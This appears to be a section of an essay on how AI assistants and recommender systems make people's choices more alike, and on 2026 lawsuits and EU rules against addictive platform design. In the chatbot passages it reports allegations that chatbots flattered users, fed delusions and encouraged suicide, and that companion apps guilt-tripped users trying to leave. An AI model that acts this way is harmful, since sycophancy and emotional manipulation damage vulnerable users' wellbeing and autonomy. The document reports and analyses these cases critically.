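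John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known case for variety. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows stronger with use, so people who do something only because it is customary get no practice in working out what they want. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of living to suit them all, and that nobody yet knows which ways are best. Societies therefore need "experiments of living", in which some people try unusual ways of living and everyone else can see how they turn out.

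Mill's argument about practice applies to an assistant even if its suggestions are excellent and differ for each person. His argument about experiments applies only if people become more alike, but it would then apply even if they had all deliberated carefully.

Variety also helps groups get things right. Suppose 11 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. Now suppose they all follow an assistant that is right 85% of the time. Each person is right more often than before, but the group's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 85%. The group's errors are also harder to spot, because when the assistant is wrong, nobody argues for the right answer. All 11 are wrong together 15% of the time, whereas the chance of this was about two in a million when they judged for themselves.

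The example exaggerates what groups lose, because real people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so their errors are never fully independent. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would beat the majority. People could also keep some of the benefit by writing down their own answer before they ask. The argument applies only to questions with a right answer, and preferring opera to football isn't an error.

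Uniformity can also entrench current mistakes. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%, but nobody knows this yet. If ten patients try each, B will come out ahead by luck about a quarter of the time. When doctors prefer different treatments, some will keep using A, and the evidence will eventually show that it is better. If every doctor follows an early recommendation to use B, they will learn more about B but nothing new about A.

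Moral and political views carry a similar risk, the kind of lock-in discussed earlier. If everyone in 1850 had consulted a model trained on the opinions of the time, the few people arguing that women should vote might have found it even harder to get people to listen.

### What agreement is good for

People may agree because they have learned the same facts. This may be largely why the two sides moved closer together in the experiment on AI advice. Keeping people's answers varied would be a poor reason to let them go on making different mistakes about their tax bills.

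Shared tastes also make it easier to do things together. Friends who like the same films spend less time arguing about what to watch. A company can make a product more cheaply if millions of people want the same one, and strangers can work together more easily when they share a language and some manners. A person with unusual tastes might prefer more ordinary ones, even if the only benefit were companionship.

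Standardisation is not new either. Printing helped to standardise spelling, schools taught national languages to children who spoke dialects at home, and broadcasting gave millions of people the same programme on the same evening. In 1859 Mill complained that people read the same things and went to the same places, and he blamed the spread of education, better communications and the growth of commerce, among other causes. Few people today would give up mass schooling to get the dialects back. Print and schools also helped people to find and defend unpopular ideas, so a technology can standardise some things while making others more varied.

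These precedents are a good reason not to treat every fall in variety as a disaster, but they offer less reassurance about private advice from an assistant. People knew that their neighbours were watching the same broadcast, so they could notice the shared message and argue about it. If an assistant gives a million people the same suggestion in private chats, worded differently for each person, they may all believe that they thought of it themselves.

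Some critics have the opposite worry. Benn and Lazar argue that personalised feeds break up the shared picture of the world that people need to act together, and the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* makes a similar argument. Both worries could be justified at once, since people might come to crave the same kinds of clip while disagreeing more about basic facts. That would be nearly the reverse of what Mill hoped for. People who agree on facts can still live in very different ways, and their agreement helps them learn from one another's experiments.

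### Can harmless influences add up to a wrong?

Suppose a small cinema needs 200 customers a week to stay open and has 220. An assistant's suggestions lead 30 of them to see the big new release elsewhere instead. All 30 enjoy themselves, but the cinema closes, and the other 190 lose something they valued. Nobody has manipulated or deceived anyone, so it is hard to say who has a complaint against whom.

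Benn and Lazar call cases like this "automated influence", the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. They argue that critics focus too much on its effects on individuals. Most targeted advertisements fail, and those that succeed mostly change small things, such as which shampoo someone buys. But a small chance of influencing each person can produce a large and fairly predictable effect on a population. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. For example, a campaign that reaches ten million people and changes one vote in 500 changes 20,000 votes.

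They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals. They argue that when an attempt is unlikely to work, a success is not much worse than a failure, since the difference is mostly luck. If changing one of those 20,000 votes were as serious as manipulating someone by a method that was almost certain to work, each of the 9,980,000 failed attempts would be nearly as serious too. That is hard to believe, so changing each vote must be a lesser wrong.

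One could reject the starting point, because a voter whose mind the campaign changed has lost something that the others haven't, however unlikely that change was. Benn and Lazar accept that the effect on that person's autonomy is the same whatever the odds were. They think only that an attempt to influence someone shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to succeed. Even so, they seem right that adding up the individual complaints misses the main problem, which is that a few people have gained the power to change what a whole population does.

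The defence that each act was harmless is much stronger for users than for the company. The 30 cinema-goers each made a separate, harmless choice, and none of them closed the cinema alone. But a company that changes its ranking rule makes one decision that affects everybody who uses the product. It can predict and measure the overall result even if it can't tell which users it has influenced.

The influence can do damage even when it fails. If people believe that feeds and chatbots control their opponents' opinions, they have less reason to listen to them or to accept the result of a vote. Benn and Lazar add that the companies know how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess.

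Individuals can't solve this by opting out. According to Benn and Lazar, a company may need training data from only about a fifth of people to make predictions about the rest, so one person's refusal to share data changes very little. One person's choices also do little to preserve variety. Someone who ignores the assistant and picks a film from a newspaper adds one unusual choice to a million similar ones, and the small cinema may close anyway.

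Benn and Lazar think the obvious collective solutions to this collective problem would concentrate power even further. A platform that promoted the most accurate material instead of the most engaging would have to decide on behalf of all its users what was accurate. They find it even less attractive to give national governments the same access to people's digital lives.

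## What have courts, laws and design changes done about these problems?

Courts and lawmakers have acted mainly against overuse, especially by children. In the United States, the main obstacle to lawsuits was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which technology companies aren't legally responsible for what their users post. Parents who sued a company over videos their child had watched struggled to get to trial because users had posted them.

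### Suing over the design

Lawyers got around this by arguing that an app is a product with a defective design. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes wherever the driver was going. Similarly, they argued, a company is responsible for infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters because it built them, whatever its users post.

A jury first accepted this argument in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the case of a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, and that at school she ran to the bathroom to check her likes. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury held Meta and Google liable for negligence, and BHRRC's *What jury verdicts against Meta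 and YouTube mean for tech companies’ accountability* reports that it also held them liable for failing to warn users. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% ($4.2 million) and Google for 30% ($1.8 million).

The jurors had to decide whether KGM's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether the defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to find that the apps had caused all of her problems. The companies pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and to her therapist's notes, which never listed social media as a factor. After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict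 over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

The companies' lawyers raised Section 230 throughout the trial, so the appeals may depend on whether a court can separate design from content. An endless feed of dull videos would not hook anyone, so the harm seems to come partly from what people post. But autoplay can keep someone watching for longer even when the videos are the same. The recommender system is the hardest feature to classify, because choosing which posts to show is a decision about both design and content.

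New Mexico avoided some of this difficulty by accusing Meta of misleading the public about safety. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury there ordered the company to pay $375 million. In August a judge added more than $500 million and ordered changes to the apps. Radsch writes in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design* that this is apparently the first time a court has found a platform to be a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

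More than 6,000 similar claims are pending in two large groups, one in California's courts and one in the federal courts. Judges chose a few as test cases to show both sides how juries respond and help them estimate what the rest are worth. But according to Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), the California test cases due for trial in July and November both ended without a verdict after companies settled. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. Settlements don't set precedents, and they leave open how often a plaintiff could prove that a particular feature caused the harm. One law professor told Bansal that causation is the companies' best line of defence.

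### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest settlement came in August 2026, less than ten days into a trial brought by four states. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

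Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, most of which must stay in place for ten years.

| Change on Facebook and Instagram | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps | On by default, and only a parent can lift it |
| No feeds, Stories or Reels from midnight to 6am | On by default |
| Most notifications muted from 8am to 3pm | On by default |
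| Number of likes hidden | On by default |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Automatic |
| A feed that the recommender does not personalise | Only if the teenager or a parent chooses it |
| No autoplay | Only if the teenager or a parent chooses it |

Direct messages remain available during the time limit and the night block. Infinite scroll isn't on the list, and a Stanford researcher criticises this omission in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

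The two-hour limit may affect fewer people than it seems. The adults in the 2020 screen-time experiment averaged 153 minutes a day on five platforms and web browsers combined, so a limit of 120 minutes on two apps would rarely have stopped a typical participant. Teenagers may use the apps more. A loose limit can still help the heaviest users, and a minority of people account for much of the unwanted time.

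About $5.3 billion of the money depends on Meta's rivals, including TikTok and YouTube, accepting similar limits and making their own payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its daily limit and extend its night block. Meta argues that teenagers who can't use one app move to another. It has an interest in seeing its competitors restricted too, but the 2020 experiment supports its argument, since people spent about half the time they saved on other apps.

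Restricting everyone at once also helps the many students who stay on a platform only because their friends are there. A teenager who is the only one in a class to put the phone away at midnight may miss something, but would miss much less if the feed were closed to the whole class.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the terms. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see whether the limits reduced use or improved sleep. Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, told Bansal and Hendrix that the company should have to show measured reductions in harm. Under such a rule, adding a prompt would not be enough if every teenager dismissed it.

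### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union can act without waiting for someone to sue. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the law up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke this law. It named infinite scroll and autoplay among the addictive features and said that the constant flow of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", according to Tamsut (2026), in *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*. The "autopilot" claim is close to the worry about habit and deliberation. The Commission said TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. It doubted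 that parental controls were enough, because parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The European Commission issued further findings in July, about protections for minors' accounts, and a third set on 6 November, about the recommender itself. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because their complaint was about repetition. For example, a video of what someone eats in a day may be harmless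 on its own but harmful when it is one of several hundred in a row.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission tested the ways out of such a loop. It found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch.

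This would address the problem of the party guest and the crisps, described earlier, because a system could no longer treat every minute of viewing as proof that the viewer wants more. But people answer questions far less often than they watch videos, so the system would have less information about them. Someone who feels low may also sincerely ask for more sad videos, and a platform that followed the request would recreate the rabbit hole. TikTok had not responded to the November findings when Martin's article appeared. The February and November findings are not final, and the company can contest both.

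### Two proposed European laws

The Commission has also proposed two laws, the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act in November. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and national governments can still change them.

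The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. That word could make the rule easy to satisfy, because a company using the video app's scoring rule described earlier could leave the weights on clicks and viewing time unchanged and add a tiny term for survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop mentioned earlier already used surveys about individual items, so some companies might comply without changing much. A stricter rule could require the other signals to make a noticeable difference to what children see.

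Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the Digital Services Act already has extensive rules on protecting minors, and that the Digital Fairness Act would cover many of the same design practices. Overlapping laws could make it harder for companies to know how to comply and for users to know which authority to complain to.

The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults as well. Article 17 treats features as addictive if they can encourage compulsive or excessive use, and lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. Another provision clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). European consumer law protects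 such decisions, so the protection would cover people who spend time on a free app without buying anything. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Companies would have to do little about addictive features beyond providing an off switch, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares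 the likely result to cookie banners, which gave people formal control but also irritated them a great deal.

This criticism seems right. An off switch helps people who know they have a problem, find the setting and leave the feature off. In the 2020 experiment, 89% of people set a binding limit, but the researchers had guided them through it. If autoplay were off by default, people who like it could turn it on with a tap, so they would lose little. Companies might nag everyone else to turn it on, although the proposal would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

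The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the category of addictive design because defining it by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too (ITIF, 2026). "Excessive" means nothing without a standard, but the standard could be people's own plans. Readers sometimes stay up too late with a novel, but few would pay to limit their reading, whereas people in the screen-time experiment gave up money to keep a tool that limited their apps. Regulators could ask companies for this kind of evidence without deciding whether heavy use is a disorder, which researchers still dispute.

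### Chatbots in court

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their cases but filed them separately. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, which makes their case more like New Mexico's against Meta than KGM's. The harms they list include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. On dependence, they cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement.

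OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, described earlier, may help both sides. OpenAI released the update without a specific test for sycophancy but began withdrawing it within days, which fits carelessness better than a plan to make people dependent. The states may not need to prove a plan if they can win by showing that the safety claims were misleading. Section 230 may also protect OpenAI less than it protects a social media company, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

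Some governments have written rules for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and bar companion services from obstructing people who want to leave.

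The reminders seem to copy rules for games and video, and may miss most of the problem. People in the British trial became more attached to a warm model in chats of five to ten minutes, and adults who had kept an AI companion for an average of 19 months spent about 47 minutes a day with it, so neither group would normally have seen a reminder. The Chinese proposal about leaving is better targeted, because several companion apps did respond to goodbyes by making users feel guilty or enticing them to stay. The EU's proposed ban on manipulative interfaces might cover these replies too, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot's reply as part of an interface.

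### Which design changes work?

Few of these rules have been in force long enough to study, but researchers have tested similar changes.

| Change | Where it appears | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limits | Meta's settlement | Adults who could set their own limits used apps 22 minutes a day less, a fall of 16% |
| Break prompts | Meta's settlement; the Commission's demands to TikTok | People stopped scrolling sooner after a pop-up than when the picture dimmed or the phone vibrated |
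| Switching off features such as infinite scroll | The Commission's demands to TikTok; the Digital Fairness Act, as an option | People reported 21% less distraction when researchers switched off several features together |
| A chronological feed | Meta's settlement, as an option | Time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, with no detectable change in political attitudes |
| Ranking by what people say they want | The Commission's demands to TikTok | A simulated Twitter feed was less angry and less partisan, but attacks on political opponents were about as common |

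The evidence is strongest for limits, because the experiment lasted twelve weeks and had a proper comparison group. But most participants could extend a limit when they reached it. Meta's version requires a parent's permission to do that, so it could work better for the teenagers it affects. It could also cause more conflict at home or lead more of them to open second accounts.

The evidence for prompts is weaker because the experiment in the table had no group that scrolled without interruption. Meta will show its prompts every 15 minutes, the same interval as in that experiment. A teenager who used the full two hours without a break would see about eight prompts a day, and might learn to dismiss them as automatically as opening the app.

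Adding friction (making it slightly harder to carry on) works better against habits than cravings. A page that ends gives someone who is swiping without thinking a moment to notice, but someone who badly wants the next clip will tap "more". Hiding likes probably has only a small effect on how often people post, since likes made only a modest difference in the posting studies described earlier.

A chronological feed clearly reduces the time people spend on it, but this alone doesn't show that they are better off, since a boring feed would do the same. Ranking by stated preferences is closer to what users would choose on reflection, but it has had the weakest test, a simulation with about twenty tweets per person. A platform could test it much better by randomly assigning people to a feed ranked this way for a year and then asking whether they would keep it.

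### Remedies for sameness

None of these rules limits how alike a product may make its users. The Commission's complaint about rabbit holes comes closest, but it concerns how narrow one person's feed becomes. TikTok could address it by showing everyone the same varied mix of videos, which would broaden each person's viewing while making people more alike.

Engineers have several ways to add variety. The simplest is to change how a language model picks its words or answers. Suppose a model that is asked for a metaphor about time gives "a river" a probability of 80%, "a thief" 15% and "a sandwich" 5%. A setting called temperature, T, changes each probability p to

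p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 they become about 59%, 26% and 15%, and the chance that two users get the same metaphor falls from 67% to 44%, but weak answers also come up more often. In practice the setting works on one word or part of a word at a time, so it may vary the wording more than the idea. Prompts can have a similar limitation. In the earlier test, telling models to avoid clichés spread their answers out without significantly increasing the number of ideas.

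A deeper limitation of random variation is that it ignores people's tastes. If an assistant picked everyone's restaurant at random, people would eat in different places. This would keep small restaurants open and produce some of Mill's experiments, but it wouldn't help anyone live in a way that suits them.

A recommender can use an explicit diversity constraint instead. After it has chosen the first item, it might score each remaining one as

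0.7 × (predicted interest) − 0.3 × (similarity to items already chosen)

Suppose a recommender scores each programme by multiplying interest by 0.7 and subtracting 0.3 times its similarity to what the viewer has already been offered. After a documentary about space, a second one with 0.9 for both interest and similarity scores 0.36. A cookery programme with 0.7 for interest and 0.1 for similarity scores 0.46, so it is offered next. This rule makes each person's recommendations more varied, but it compares items only within one person's list. If everyone is offered the same popular cookery programme, the rule makes people more alike.

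To reduce convergence, the system has to take account of what other people are getting. One way is to rank already popular items lower. In the simulated shop described earlier, this undid most of the concentration of sales that the standard recommender had caused. Another is to stop treating a click on the system's own recommendation as a free choice. Correcting for this in a simulation reduced the excess similarity between users and increased their enjoyment, which suggests that some sameness is an error companies would have their own reasons to fix. Both results come from simulations in which people's tastes were fixed.

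Competition between models could help too. Suppose each assistant always recommends its own favourite film. The chance that two randomly chosen users get the same film is the sum of the squares of the assistants' market shares:

| Market shares | If favourites differ | If all share one favourite |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant with 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 66% | 100% |
| Three with a third each | 33% | 100% |

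So competition does little to preserve variety if one company dominates, and nothing if competing assistants respond in the same way. The earlier tests of open-ended requests and of a simulated freight market suggest that assistants often do respond in the same way. Rules that created more competitors would help only if those competitors trained their models differently.

### When one remedy undoes another

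Personalisation is the most obvious way to protect differences between people, but it conflicts with several of the other aims. In the experiments with AI agents, a personalised agent made more distinctive choices than a generic one, but its choices covered a narrower range. It also needed a description of the user, which in one study came from their past conversations with ChatGPT. A company that holds such a description can use it to recommend a film the user will love, but also to work out when they are least able to stop watching.

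People can get some of the benefit of personalisation without a profile by telling the assistant what they want. A shopper who gives a budget and a colour reveals two facts, and the assistant no longer has to fall back on its usual choice. This works well for watches, but less well when people ask for help because they don't know what they would like, as they often do.

Protective measures can also require more data about users. Meta must distinguish children, teenagers and adults within a year, so it will have to estimate adults' ages too. Its daily limit also counts time on any of a person's other accounts that Meta can detect. To keep a depressed user out of a rabbit hole, a platform may need to infer that the user is depressed, which would also be valuable information to an advertiser.

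The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, which avoids this problem. But the effect of such a feed on convergence depends on what replaces the profile. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts each person follows, so people who follow different accounts still see different things. On a video app where many people follow hardly anyone, the easiest replacement is a list of popular videos, and then everyone who opts out of personalisation sees the same ones.
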